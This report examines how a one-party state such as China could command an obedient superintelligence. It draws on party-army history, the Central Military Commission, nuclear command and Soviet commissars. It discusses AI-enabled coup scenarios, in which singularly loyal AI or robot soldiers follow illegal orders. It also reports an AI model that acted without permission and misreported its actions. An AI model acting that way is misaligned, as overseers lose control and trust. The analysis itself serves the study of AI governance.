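# Command of a superintelligence by a ruling party in a one-party state

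## Party command and state command

A one-party state is a country in which one political party governs permanently and no rival can lawfully replace it. Other parties may exist, as in China, where eight minor parties operate with the ruling party's approval. In some one-party states, the armed forces answer to the party rather than to the government or the nation. The leading current example is China's military, the People's Liberation Army. China's armed forces "formally and explicitly serve the Party, not the country", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of the US Congress.

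A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Suppose one exists, it obeys, and a ruling party has the right to command it, much as the Chinese Communist Party has the right to command its army. Who gives the orders? What happens to the superintelligence when the party's leaders quarrel, or when one of them dies? Does anyone hold the commander to account?

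Under party command, the final authority to give orders belongs to a political party and its organs. Under state command, it belongs to public offices that a constitution sets up, such as a legislature, a president or a cabinet. Ministries in a one-party state also issue orders routinely, so final authority depends on whose orders stand when a ministry and the party disagree.

This report assumes an obedient superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what its recognised commander tells it. The AI systems of 2026 do not meet that standard. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests the model had carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes it did not accurately disclose what it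 had done. Models also differ in how obedient they are. OpenAI rates its released model GPT-6 Astra as better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

Assuming that a superintelligence obeys its "recognised commander" perfectly isolates the political problem of who that commander is. If the system did not obey, it would hardly matter which party organ had the right to instruct it. A machine cannot take orders from a party with 100 million members until somebody settles which members give them and by what procedure.

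Very little writing addresses this exact question, but three related bodies of work each cover part of it. Historians and political scientists who study party-armies (armies whose first loyalty is to a party) have described how communist parties kept soldiers obedient, but those soldiers were human beings who could hesitate, desert or mutiny. Theorists of autocracy have explained how rulers share power with colleagues and how they lose it, but they also assume that a ruler needs other people. Newer work on AI and the concentration of power drops that assumption. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest treatment among the works used here. It describes how leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. Forethought holds that the danger exists under any political system, but it directs its remedies at democracies.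 Conclusions about a party commanding a superintelligence are therefore inferences from human armies or from AI in other political settings, and they deserve less confidence than the history and the rules they are based on.

### The organs of party and state

China has one constitution for the party and another for the state. The current party constitution dates from October 2022, and the party journal Qiushi published it in English as *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023). China Daily published the state constitution in English as *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018). The table lists the main organs under each, with sizes from the Congressional Research Service as of April 2026.

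| Organ | Size | Who chooses it | Power on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party: National Congress | varies | party delegates' electors | meets every five years; elects the Central Committee; amends the party constitution |
| Party: Central Committee | 205 | National Congress | directs party work between congresses; alone decides major national policies |
| Party: Politburo | 23 | Central Committee | uses the Central Committee's powers between its full meetings |
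| Party: Politburo Standing Committee | 7 | Central Committee | shares those powers with the Politburo |
| Party: general secretary | 1 | Central Committee, from the Standing Committee | convenes the Politburo and its Standing Committee |
| State: National People's Congress | nearly 3,000 | mainly provincial-level congresses | passes laws; elects the president; decides on war and peace |
| State: State Council (the cabinet) | premier, vice premiers, ministers and others | National People's Congress | runs the administration |
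| State: president | 1 | National People's Congress | promulgates laws and makes appointments that the legislature has decided |

In practice, the party's leaders direct its congress, though on paper their authority comes from it. The political scientist Thornton (2021), in *Of Constitutions, Campaigns and Commissions*, finds that the congress has never exercised the authority the party constitution gives it, and that it endorses resolutions the incumbent leadership has already settled. The seven men of the Standing Committee are the country's top decision-makers.

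The same seven also lead the state. Xi Jinping is both general secretary and president. The presidency is the lesser post, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a head-of-state position with limited responsibilities. Li Qiang, who ranks second in the party, is premier. Zhao Leji, who ranks third, heads the legislature, the National People's Congress. The party draws up the lists of candidates from which all the delegates are chosen, and a third of the delegates are senior party or government officials. The pattern repeats at lower levels, down to small towns. Party secretaries outrank governors in the provinces and mayors in the cities.

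The party also makes decisions from inside state bodies. Thornton cites the legal scholar Ling Li, who describes how party members with executive posts in a state body form a "party group" there. The group deliberates privately and reaches a collective decision, which the state body then issues as its own. A state body's name on an order is therefore poor evidence of who is in command. A superintelligence that took formal instructions only from the State Council could still be under party command if party groups had decided those instructions beforehand.

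None of this means the party is united. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012) describes a party committed to a permanent monopoly on power, whose leaders and institutions compete at every level for the interests they represent. The study predates Xi's rule, and the balance among the leaders has shifted since, but the party's monopoly has never required internal agreement.

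### Democratic centralism

The party turns many opinions into one order through democratic centralism, the Leninist rule that members may debate before a decision but must carry it out afterwards. Mao Zedong set out the classic Chinese version in 1938, which the party calls the four obediences: the individual obeys the organisation, the minority obeys the majority, the lower level obeys the higher, and everybody obeys the Central Committee. Article 10 of the current party constitution keeps all four and requires obedience to the National Congress as well as the Central Committee.

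If a provincial party committee orders each city to close some of its coal mines, Article 16 allows a city committee that thinks its quota is ruinous to ask the province to revise the decision. If the province refuses, the city must close the mines and may not disagree publicly, though it may still report the matter to the level above the province. Article 4 similarly allows an official on the city committee who voted against closure to take his reservations to higher bodies, as far up as the Central Committee, provided that he resolutely carries out the closures in the meantime.

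Article 17 requires a vote on any major issue. If the two sides are nearly equal, the body should delay, investigate and vote again, except in an emergency, when the majority view prevails at once. In exceptional cases a divided body may ask the level above for a ruling. That works for a city or a province, but a divided Standing Committee can turn only to the wider Politburo and the Central Committee, and under the party constitution the Central Committee need only meet once a year.

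The meaning of democratic centralism has changed considerably. Thornton traces the term to resolutions that both wings of the Russian Social Democrats passed in 1905, which guaranteed members a part in debate and the right to elect and recall party officers. By 1921 the Bolsheviks, the wing that had taken power in Russia, associated it more with iron discipline from above. The Chinese party wrote it into its constitution in 1927. In 2016 the party revised its 1980 code of political conduct and replaced a section headed "Adherence to collective leadership and opposition to personal arbitrary rule" with one on democratic centralism. The meeting that approved the change also named Xi the "core" of the party's leadership.

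Thornton reads the revision as a demotion of collective leadership, the post-Mao commitment to rule by a group. The case is strong, but the party constitution of 2022 still requires party committees to decide major issues collectively and still bans personality cults. The emphasis has changed, however, and Thornton argues that the leadership finds the principle useful because it is ambiguous.

### Three meanings of "the party commands"

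A party organized this way could command a superintelligence in at least three senses, and the differences between them would matter far more when the party directs a machine than when it writes a slogan.

The party could command as an organisation with rules. Orders would then come from whichever body the party constitution makes responsible for the matter, acting by the prescribed vote. Article 17 bars every member, "whatever his or her position", from deciding a major issue alone, except in an emergency that makes an individual decision unavoidable. The member must then report the decision to the organisation immediately afterwards. Outside such an emergency, a superintelligence built to obey the party in this sense would refuse a general secretary's order on a major issue if the responsible body had not approved it.

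The phrase could instead refer to the party's top body. Article 23 lets the Politburo and its Standing Committee use the Central Committee's powers between full meetings. If a machine followed the orders of a majority of the Standing Committee, four people could direct it. The 198 Central Committee members outside the Standing Committee would have no say until the next full meeting, and perhaps not then.

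"The party" could also mean its leader, and the party's texts give some support to this reading too. Article 3 obliges every member to uphold Xi's position as the core of the party. According to The Star's *What is China's Central Military Commission and how does it operate*, members of the commission, the party's highest military body, must maintain absolute political loyalty to its chairman, Xi. A superintelligence bound in the same way would have what Forethought calls singular loyalty, meaning obedience that its builders openly direct to one person or a very small group. A Standing Committee of seven might also count as such a group.

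The three arrangements produce the same orders as long as the leader has the votes and the organs follow their procedures, so nobody can tell them apart until there is a quarrel. Suppose the general secretary instructs the machine to detain two Standing Committee colleagues on the eve of a vote that he expects to lose. A machine loyal to the leader detains them. One that answers to the Standing Committee does nothing until four of its seven members agree. One bound by the party's rules needs a decision from the competent organ, reached through the proper procedure. A machine bound by the state constitution would instead apply Article 37, which permits an arrest only if a court or a procuratorate (the state prosecutor's office) approves or orders it, regardless of party rank.

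The constitution of China's ruling party proclaims the party's "absolute leadership" over the army, and the state military commission has the same members as the party's military commission. The state constitution, read alone, nevertheless describes something close to state command. Under Article 29, the armed forces "belong to the people." The legislature decides on war and peace, and it elects and can remove the chairman of the state military commission, which leads the forces. Political parties must obey the law, and the party constitution accepts this.

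A machine that followed the state constitution to the letter might still be subject to party command. Article 67 gives the power to interpret the constitution to the standing committee of the legislature, which is headed by the party's third-ranking official. Chinese legal scholars disagree about how far written rules bind the party. In Thornton's account, Jiang Shigong maintains that the party constitution takes precedence over the state's and can contain the party's routine exercise of power. Ling Li and Wenzhang Zhou argue that both documents leave out fundamental questions of government, and that the resulting "constitutional vacuum" gives leaders the greatest possible freedom to act. If Li and Zhou are right, neither constitution would give a machine much guidance in the most important disputes.

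State command of a superintelligence would therefore take more than writing a constitution into its instructions. People outside the commander's control would need the power to declare an order unlawful, and the machine would have to be built to accept their ruling over the commander's. Democracies could fail to provide this. Forethought describes a scenario in which a government under military pressure rushes to deploy robot soldiers. Their builders train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup.

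## How the Chinese Communist Party commands its army

The Chinese Communist Party raised its first troops in 1927 and founded the People's Republic in 1949. In the years between, the soldiers took their orders from the party because it had no national government of its own for them to serve. The rule that the party commands the army dates from that time and still applies.

### The party and the gun

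In December 1929 delegates from the Fourth Red Army, which Mao Zedong led with its commander, Zhu De, met in the village of Gutian in Fujian province. Some officers believed that an army's job was only to fight, and that its political staff should work under its military headquarters. Mao drafted a resolution, which the conference adopted, condemning this as the "purely military viewpoint". He argued that the Red Army existed to carry out the revolution's political tasks, so it also had to spread propaganda, organise and arm the peasants and help set up local governments. He warned that an army concerned only with fighting might end up controlling the government.

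The famous wording comes from November 1938, when Mao told the Central Committee that the party commands the gun and that "the gun must never be allowed to command the Party". He had in mind Zhang Guotao, a party leader with a larger army than Mao's, who had set up a rival Central Committee in 1935. Mao said that nobody should follow Zhang's example again, and that Communists should fight for military power for the party and never for themselves.

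The principle forbids generals to decide politics and party leaders to treat troops as their own. Party leaders also invoke it against anyone who wants the army to serve the state instead of the party. Xi Jinping has warned of "antagonistic forces" in China and abroad that want to nationalise or depoliticise the armed forces, according to *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, the political scientist Lim's study of Xi's military reforms. The ban on personal armies has been the hardest to keep. Mao chaired the party's military commission and its forerunners from the 1930s until he died in 1976, according to The Star.

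### One order on its way down

If Xi ordered a brigade on the coast opposite Taiwan to move to its embarkation ports, he would do so as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission (CMC), which makes most of the decisions on strategy, equipment, personnel and funding that a defence ministry makes elsewhere. The commission's work rules are not public, but Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* quotes a Chinese journal article that cites them. The rules require the chairman's approval for troop operations and his signature on every official document issued in the commission's name. A vice-chairman therefore cannot properly order the brigade to move on his own authority.

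The order then passes to the commission's Joint Operations Command Centre, where Xi is commander-in-chief, and on to the Eastern Theatre Command, one of five regional headquarters. Before the 2016 reforms, it would have gone through one of four "general departments", whose heads sat on the commission. Snape cites the American analysts Joel Wuthnow and Phillip Saunders, who found that senior officers in those departments often had too much power and did not always respond to the central leadership. Xi abolished the departments, so his orders could no longer stall there.

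At the theatre command, and at each level below it, the order reaches a party committee. The committee includes the unit's commander and other senior officers, all of them party members, and it decides collectively how the unit will carry out major tasks. It could slow the move by raising practical objections or asking the level above for fresh instructions, but under democratic centralism it has no right to refuse. The party's regulations on its organisation in the military also allow it to change which party bodies a theatre's committee answers to, and which it directs, for the length of a combat mission.

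A political commissar chairs the committee. He is a party officer who serves beside the commander and is responsible for the unit's loyalty. If the brigade commander hesitated, the commissar could press him in committee and report him to higher levels. The commissar could also hesitate, and the commander would have trouble moving the brigade without his cooperation. But a Chinese commissar is a career soldier, whereas the Bolsheviks appointed commissars to watch officers they had inherited from the tsar. Lim concludes that the system is not a parallel party apparatus that watches the military and blocks it when necessary.

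The civilian party secretary of a province or city often served as "first commissar" of the local reserve units and led their party committee meetings, until the reforms ended this practice in 2016. Even before then, some analysts regarded the first commissars as part-timers with incomplete authority over the units.

The political work department has little say over current orders and exerts its influence mainly through appointments to command. Its director keeps the political files on senior officers and recommends them for promotion. Admiral Miao Hua held that job until his removal in November 2024, according to *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (Saunders 2026). The files are of little use for identifying reliable officers, because all senior officers belong to the party and profess loyalty to it. Lim also describes the promotion process as opaque to anyone outside the army.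 Earlier research by Wuthnow, which Saunders summarises, found that promotions were shared proportionally among the parts of the force and went to each age group in turn. A leader who follows that custom must choose his generals from a small pool that the army has already formed.

Discipline inspectors check afterwards for corruption and failure to carry out instructions. They once worked as part of the party committee in each unit, so they were investigating the people they served with. Xi complained that higher-level teams or ordinary soldiers and citizens had exposed most corrupt officers, while the committees alongside those officers had found almost nothing and sometimes covered up for them. He moved the inspectors under a commission that answers to the CMC, which gave him a separate source of information about commanders, commissars and committees.

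A brigade commander who ignored the order would therefore face his committee, his commissar and the inspectors, and his career would end. None of these overseers is responsible for asking whether the chairman should have given the order. Their controls detect disobedience, which an obedient superintelligence would by definition not commit. Copying them for such a machine would therefore be redundant, and would leave whoever gives the orders as free as before. In a human army, the remaining check is that an officer may refuse, as General Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when his superiors wanted his troops in Beijing.

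The controls have not worked especially well even on soldiers. Saunders writes that the army essentially polices itself through uniformed commissars and inspectors, and he judges that corruption eventually reached these monitors too. The 2016 reforms strengthened the monitoring, but the army still polices itself. Saunders says one option for Xi is to use outside monitors, for example by giving the civilian Ministry of State Security access to military communications, but the army's autonomy has so far ruled this out.

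### Two commissions with the same members

China's 1982 constitution established a second Central Military Commission, which belongs to the state. The Star describes the arrangement as an attempt to fit the party's absolute control of the military into the structure of a modern constitutional state. The party's Central Committee decides who sits on the party commission. Some months later, the legislature elects the chairman of the state commission and approves the other members he nominates.

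On paper, the state commission answers to the legislature. Article 94 of the state constitution makes the commission's chairman responsible to the legislature and its standing committee, and Article 67 gives the standing committee the task of supervising the commission's work. Article 92 requires the State Council, China's cabinet, to report on its work as well as be responsible to the legislature, but Article 94 does not require the commission's chairman to report.

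In practice the legislature votes for people the party has already picked. The defence ministry adds no separate civilian control, because its main work is diplomacy and public relations.

Some scholars nevertheless think the state's role has grown. Lim cites Andrew Scobell, who argued in 2006 that reforms under Deng Xiaoping had turned a party-army into a "party-state-army" that both party and state supervised. This was partly right, since the legislature gave civilian agencies a place to observe the military and report problems to party leaders. Lim doubts that this amounts to oversight. Soldiers and officials meet in such bodies mainly to coordinate policy, and they may collude against the party's instructions. The army also has its own deputies in the legislature, who speak up on defence. Military prosecutors handle cases against officers suspected of crimes in secret, and journalists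 do not get the access to the army that they occasionally get to civilian agencies.

The two commissions could still have different chairmen for a few months at a time. Snape calculates that four to six months pass between the party's choice of its military commission and the legislature's vote on the state one. A chairman whom the party has just replaced still heads the state commission during that interval. Until 2017 only the state constitution gave "the chairman" overall responsibility, so in a crisis support could have formed around the outgoing chairman. Human officers would probably have known whom to follow, but a machine whose instructions named only "the chairman of the Central Military Commission" would have had two men who fit that description.

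### The chairman responsibility system

The chairman responsibility system gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission, rather than the commission as a group, the final decision on military matters. It began as a few words in the state constitution and has grown under Xi into a body of regulations. Many of the texts are secret, so the table follows the sequence that Snape reconstructed from published rules, official interviews and Chinese journal articles.

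| Year | Text | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | State constitution | Gave the chairman of the state commission overall responsibility for its work |
| 2012 | Revised work rules of the CMC | Wrote the system into the commission's own procedures, at its first executive meeting under Xi |
| 2014 | A document on putting the system into practice | Introduced three mechanisms: requests and reports, inspection, and information services |
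| 2017 | Party constitution | Gave the chairman of the party commission the same overall responsibility |
| 2018 | A package of regulations | Accompanied a special inspection tour, in which six teams checked compliance with the system |
| 2020 | Regulations on party organisation in the military | Set out who answers for enforcement at each level |

Beyond troop movements, the rules require the chairman to approve the appointment and removal of senior officers, large changes to the army's organisation, military budgets, major weapons programmes and important exchanges with foreign armed forces. The vice-chairmen "assist" him. They and the other members need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops, and according to The Star they must also seek approval for time off and public appearances.

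The three mechanisms of 2014 exist to keep the chairman informed and to make sure his decisions take effect. A theatre commander who wants to hold a major exercise asks for instructions first and reports afterwards on how he carried them out. Inspectors check his account and press him to correct any failings. Information services are supposed to give the chairman verified reports selected for their usefulness. Snape notes that if too many people ask for instructions, decisions pile up at the top.

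Xi had reason to want such machinery. The chairman is normally the only civilian on the commission, and Lim points out that a civilian without military experience has to rely on a few senior officers, who in practice run the army. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the vice-chairmen had considerable autonomy. The party later condemned two of them, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, for hollowing out the chairman responsibility system. Snape observes that party rules often apply retrospectively, so an officer can be condemned years later for conduct that seemed legitimate at the time.

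The system also determines who commands the army on the party's behalf. Between 1981 and Xi's rise in 2012, the general secretary and the chairman of the Central Military Commission were different people for more than a third of the time. Deng chaired the commission while Hu Yaobang, and later Zhao Ziyang, served as general secretary. In 1987 the party dropped its requirement that the chairman come from the Politburo Standing Committee. Jiang Zemin stayed on as chairman until 2004, two years after he had left the Central Committee. Under Xi's doctrine, such arrangements are a mistake, and the general secretary should hold both posts.

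Scholars disagree about how much the system has changed. Lim calls the renewed emphasis on it largely rhetorical and sees no meaningful institutional change in relations between the party and the army. Snape maintains that the new rules alter how leaders make and enforce decisions, whether or not they work as intended. I̶n̶ ̶p̶a̶r̶t̶

 they are asking different questions. Lim looks for any party body, other than the chairman, that gained power to supervise the army, and finds none. Snape looks at what the chairman himself gained, and finds a good deal. Both findings fit the same picture, in which the chairman has a firmer hold on the army and the rest of the party has no firmer hold on either. Saunders adds a caution about practice. He thinks that Xi, for all the rules, went on respecting many of the army's institutional interests until the purges of 2023 to 2026, partly because one man cannot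 attend to everything and needs allies in uniform.

### One-man command and committee rule

The party constitution forbids any member to decide a major issue alone except in an emergency, but it also gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for the commission's work. It does not explain how the two rules fit together, though a lawyer might treat the second as an exception to the first. Official doctrine avoids the difficulty by describing the chairman responsibility system as the fundamental mechanism for realising the party's absolute leadership of the army, which implies that the chairman's decisions are the party's decisions.

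Under Hu Jintao, the Central Military Commission had 11 members, including the commanders of the services. Lim describes it as evolving into a more conventional party committee whose leading members divided the work among themselves. In 2017 Xi Jinping cut it to seven members and changed which offices carried a seat. The rules on meetings strengthen the chairman's control more than the cut did. According to Snape, the chairman must approve the commission's executive and enlarged meetings and their agendas, and he either presides or chooses the vice-chairman who will. Even a majority of the members would therefore need his permission to hold a meeting at which they could oppose him.

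The party's senior political bodies provide little check in ordinary times. Lim reports that Xi has kept to Mao's formula, under which the Politburo runs political affairs and the commission runs military affairs. No other civilian on the Politburo may handle army business, and party bodies outside the army may not interfere in its appointments or discipline. The commission's chairman may settle a major question himself, but party committees still govern every unit below the commission, and a brigade commander must take such a question to his committee.

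If a party copied this arrangement and placed a superintelligence under its military commission, the system would come under a command structure in which one person's approval has already replaced collective decisions. For the party's organs to command the superintelligence, the party would need a different structure from the one that now controls the army.

### Who may order a nuclear launch

Of the things a ruling party now commands, nuclear weapons come closest to being able to decide a war by themselves. China's leaders have kept them under unusually tight control. The CMC has commanded the missile force directly since 1967, while it directs the army, navy and air force through regional commands. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) reports that both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise the alerting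 and use of nuclear weapons.

If that is right, the party applies a stricter rule to nuclear weapons than to a brigade. The second approval, from the Standing Committee, is the main check, because under the chairman responsibility system the chairman largely decides whether the commission consents. He also sits on the Standing Committee, so any restraint would have to come from its other six members.

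Other accounts leave the Standing Committee out. A 2016 paper from the US National Defense University Press says the CMC alone holds the authority. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* draws on a 2004 Chinese military text which suggests that the commission, or perhaps its chairman alone, may order a launch. Cunningham's evidence for dual approval is a 2015 Chinese military book, the most recent of these Chinese texts, but it too predates the 2017 amendment. The legal framework for nuclear command is not public. Outsiders cannot say with confidence whether the law requires the Standing Committee's consent, whether seeking it is a custom, or whether the chairman could now act without it.

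According to Cunningham, an order would probably go from the CMC to the Joint Operations Command Centre, then to the headquarters of the Rocket Force (the service that operates China's land-based missiles), and down through a missile base, a brigade and a battalion to a launch company. If communications fail, an officer can carry the order by hand. An automated network also lets commanders skip levels and send orders straight to a launch unit, which makes it harder for an enemy to cut off the missiles by destroying one headquarters. Skipping levels would presumably also bypass the commissars and party committees at those levels, although the published evidence does not describe their part in a launch.

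As its strongest safeguard, China has physically separated most of its nuclear warheads from its missiles in peacetime, storing the warheads in a central depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province.

According to Cunningham's 2019 account, China stores its nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, and the warheads leave the depot only after the leadership has raised the alert level. Specialists call measures to prevent an unauthorised launch negative control. China's leaders have given it priority over positive control, the assurance that weapons will fire when leaders want them to. They have kept the warheads separate even though this makes the force more vulnerable to a surprise attack and China probably also has electronic locks, which seem to serve the same purpose.

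Because warheads are stored apart from missiles, a launch needs people to open the depot, move the warheads and fit them to the missiles, and any of them might notice that something was wrong. A superintelligence could do much of the planning and execution itself. A party that wanted similar protection would have to keep the superintelligence apart from something it needed, such as its computing power or access to weapons, and give control of that resource to people who did not answer to the commander alone. China's rules on nuclear weapons offer no model for such independent control, because everyone in the chain of command answers to the same chairman.

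The old arrangement is under pressure because leaders may have less time to decide. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that China is probably adopting "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. Leaders would then have only minutes to confer. Cheng is uncertain how much authority they would delegate and how much verification they would demand, and she warns that military writings do not necessarily reflect leaders' views. Submarines add to the pressure, since no officer can carry an order by hand to a boat that has lost contact. Cunningham found no evidence in 2019 that China's leaders had delegated launch authority in advance, but she thought submarines might lead them to consider it.

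The only known alert of China's nuclear missile force came in October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union. Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, was running the army and put all of it on alert. Historians disagree about whether he meant to include the missiles, and very little reliable evidence of his intentions survives. The missiles were few, and none had the range to reach a Soviet city. Regulations had placed the missile force under the commission's direct control two years earlier.

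## What the Soviet experience shows

Much of the system that keeps China's army under party command, including the political commissar, came from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Communist Party relied on that system for seven decades and still had much of it in place when the party lost power in August 1991. Chinese leaders and Western scholars disagree about why the party fell.

### Two signatures on one order

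In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed an army and had few people who knew how to run one. Leon Trotsky, who led the new Red Army, recruited officers who had served the tsar. More than 8,000 joined within weeks, and 30,000 were serving by the end of the year, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Trotsky later wrote in *The Red Army on a Peace Footing* (1923) that the revolutionaries lacked military skills, while the soldiers either did not know about the revolution or did not want to know about it.

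Trotsky's decree of April 1918, *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*, paired each commander with a commissar. The commissar received the same reports as the commander and countersigned his orders. An order from a Military Council, a collective command body, was valid only if at least one commissar had signed it.

Suppose a former tsarist colonel wanted to pull his regiment back across a river. If the regiment's commissar thought the retreat was a military mistake, he had to let it go ahead and complain to the council above. He could stop it only if he had grounds to believe the colonel's motive was counterrevolutionary, such as leaving a town open to the enemy. By signing the order, the commissar vouched only for the colonel's motives. The order then had the force of law, and he had to make sure the troops obeyed it. A commissar who knowingly let troops disobey faced dismissal and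 prosecution.

This arrangement is weak because a treacherous plan and a bad one can look the same on paper, especially to someone without military knowledge. A party official who countersigned a superintelligence's plans would be in a worse position than the commissar, because he would understand even less of what he was signing. He would also need to know whether the person instructing the system meant to use it against the party, and the plan might not show that.

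### The reversals of 1925 to 1942

Trotsky expected the pairing of commissars and commanders to be temporary. In 1923 he ordered commissars to learn command and commanders to learn political leadership, until one person could do both jobs. In 1925 the army began giving sole command to commanders who belonged to the party. Stalin later changed the system four times in under six years.

| Date | Arrangement | Circumstances | Main cost |
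|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Dual command | Civil war, with former tsarist officers in command | Orders wait for a second signature |
| From 1925 | One-man command, in stages | Peace and a smaller army | The party gives up its veto inside many units |
| May 1937 | Dual command | Stalin's purge of the officer corps | Commanders lose authority |
| August 1940 | One-man command | Heavy losses in the war against Finland | The party gives up the veto again |
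| July 1941 | Dual command | German invasion | Two people share responsibility during a retreat |
| October 1942 | One-man command | Battle of Stalingrad | The party gives up the veto for good |

The harm attributed to the commissars is partly inferred. Stalin made each of his changes during or just after a purge or a war, so historians cannot easily separate the commissars' effect from everything else that was happening to the army.

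In 1937 Stalin distrusted the army's political overseers as well as its officers. Yan Gamarnik, the head of the army's political administration, killed himself at the end of May as the purge reached him, and the secret police arrested many commissars along with the commanders.

The wartime regulations gave commissars two duties that were hard to combine. As *Political Administration of the Red Army* records, a commissar had to strengthen his commander's authority and also exercise "rigid control" over the fulfilment of orders from above. Commissars had also begun helping with tactical decisions, which Trotsky had reserved for the commander. Time's report on their abolition, *World Battlefronts No More Commissars*, listed this among their jobs, along with checking officers' loyalty.

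The 1942 decree, in Seventeen Moments' *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), gives two official reasons for ending the system. The party had introduced commissars when it distrusted its officers, who had since proved their devotion in battle, and keeping commissars could become "a drag" on the running of the troops. The commander became responsible for political life in his unit and received a deputy for political work. The deputy could still report him but could no longer refuse to countersign his orders.

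Stalin restored the requirement for a second signature on military orders when he feared losing control of the army, and dropped it when he wanted the army to fight better. A party that required two officials to approve each major action by a superintelligence would probably feel the same pressure to drop the rule in wartime. The pressure would be stronger because the system could act much faster than two officials could review its actions.

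### The controls after the war

The Main Political Administration, which ran the political officers, was part of the defence ministry and also worked as a department of the party's Central Committee, so its head answered to both. The political officers taught ideology, guided the party cells in each unit and influenced promotions. Lepingwell (1992), in *Soviet Civil-Military Relations and the August Coup*, adds that the party drew all officers into party activity to keep them from forming political groups of their own.

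The KGB, the Soviet security police, handled counterintelligence inside the armed forces. Its men served alongside the troops but reported through the KGB's own chain, so Soviet leaders could compare their reports with those of commanders and political officers. According to Saunders, Xi Jinping has lacked this kind of outside monitor because of the Chinese army's autonomy.

The general secretary chaired the Defence Council, a small body that settled the main questions of military policy. The 1977 Soviet constitution made the council a state organ, with members confirmed by the legislature's presidium. But as in China, the chairman's power came from his party post rather than his state title.

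Soviet leaders separated custody of nuclear warheads from the authority to use them. The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate kept the stored warheads, and regional military headquarters had no accurate records of the real names and locations of the directorate's units. According to the Federation of American Scientists, access to the stores was controlled in several layers, which made it virtually impossible for an unauthorised person to reach a warhead.

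Soviet leaders authorised a nuclear launch by sending a coded message to the General Staff. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* cites Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the 1991 coup, as saying that at least three people had identical nuclear briefcases. They were Mikhail Gorbachev, who was both president and general secretary; the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov; and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev. All three could use the codes to authorise a strike. No party committee had a briefcase, so the party's control of these weapons depended on the loyalty of the men who had them.

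### Were party and army rivals?

Western scholars had long argued about how much the controls mattered. In *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party*, Kolkowicz (1966) described the army and the party as institutions in conflict. His main evidence was the control system, which he followed from the 1920s to the early 1960s. Political officers, party cells and secret police watched the same units, and he took this as a sign of deep distrust. Officers wanted to run their own profession, while the party feared that a closed elite with weapons would become a rival. He found that the party loosened its controls when a foreign threat was acute or its leaders were divided, and tightened them afterwards. The power struggle after Stalin's death had weakened the controls, and more complex weapons were making officers harder to replace.

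William Odom, an American army officer and scholar, found that the Soviet party and army had similar values and working habits. The Bolsheviks had taken power by force and ran their party on military lines. Party officials and generals needed similar skills, and they agreed on devoting a large part of the economy to arms. Odom accepted that there were quarrels, but he thought most were within each institution, between lower and higher levels, or between parts of the army that wanted different things. He considered political officers part of the army, and thought they might make it more effective.

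In *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), the political scientist Timothy Colton concluded that political officers were in practice more often the commanders' allies than their monitors. He also found that army officers had a large say in defence policy and a smaller one in wider social questions. They seldom tried to influence who ruled, and when they did, as in the arrest of the security chief Lavrenty Beria in 1953 and the leadership crisis of 1957, they helped one group of party leaders against another. Colton argued that the party kept the army's support by letting it manage its own affairs, consulting it as an expert and pursuing goals that most officers shared.

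On this evidence, the army obeyed the party as part of a bargain, and might stop obeying if the party stopped keeping its side. The party largely did stop under Gorbachev, who cut the armed forces, withdrew troops from Eastern Europe and let the press criticise the generals. Kolkowicz's theory can also account for the strain of those years, but it explains the decades of calm before them less well, and by 1985 Kolkowicz himself was calling the army the party's most loyal institution. Odom's theory had the opposite problem, since it gave little reason to expect a break.

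An obedient superintelligence would have no budget or profession to protect, so the conflict that Kolkowicz described would disappear, and so would Colton's bargain. That bargain gave officers some protection against their rulers, because a leader who needed their support had to consider what they would accept. He would not have to do this with the superintelligence.

### The end of the monopoly

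Article 6 of the Soviet constitution gave the Communist Party the leading role in society. In February 1990 the Central Committee agreed to give up that position, and in March the legislature removed it from the constitution and created a presidency, which Gorbachev took. In *The Fundamental Reasons, Lessons, and Insights*, Li Shenming, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls the change a fatal blow to the Soviet system and uses it to argue against similar reforms in China.

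The party's structure in the army changed less than the constitution did. By January 1991 Gorbachev had renamed the Main Political Administration and placed it under the defence ministry alone, but party organisations remained in the forces, with their own committee. Lepingwell notes that party membership in the military had been fairly constant since the early 1970s. It dipped in 1989, but the decline reversed in 1990.

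Control was weakening more outside Russia. Conscription nearly collapsed in the Baltic republics, Georgia and Moldavia, and several republics wanted their own armies. *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union* compares all 15 republics and finds that subordinates defected in 13 of them and commanders in three.

### Three days in August 1991

Gorbachev planned to sign a treaty on 20 August that would have given the republics more power. On 18 August a group of senior officials sent a delegation to his holiday house in Crimea to demand his support for a state of emergency. He refused, and they isolated him there. The next morning an eight-man committee announced that it had taken power. Its members included Yazov, the minister who ran the army, and its apparent ringleader, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, which monitored the army from outside.

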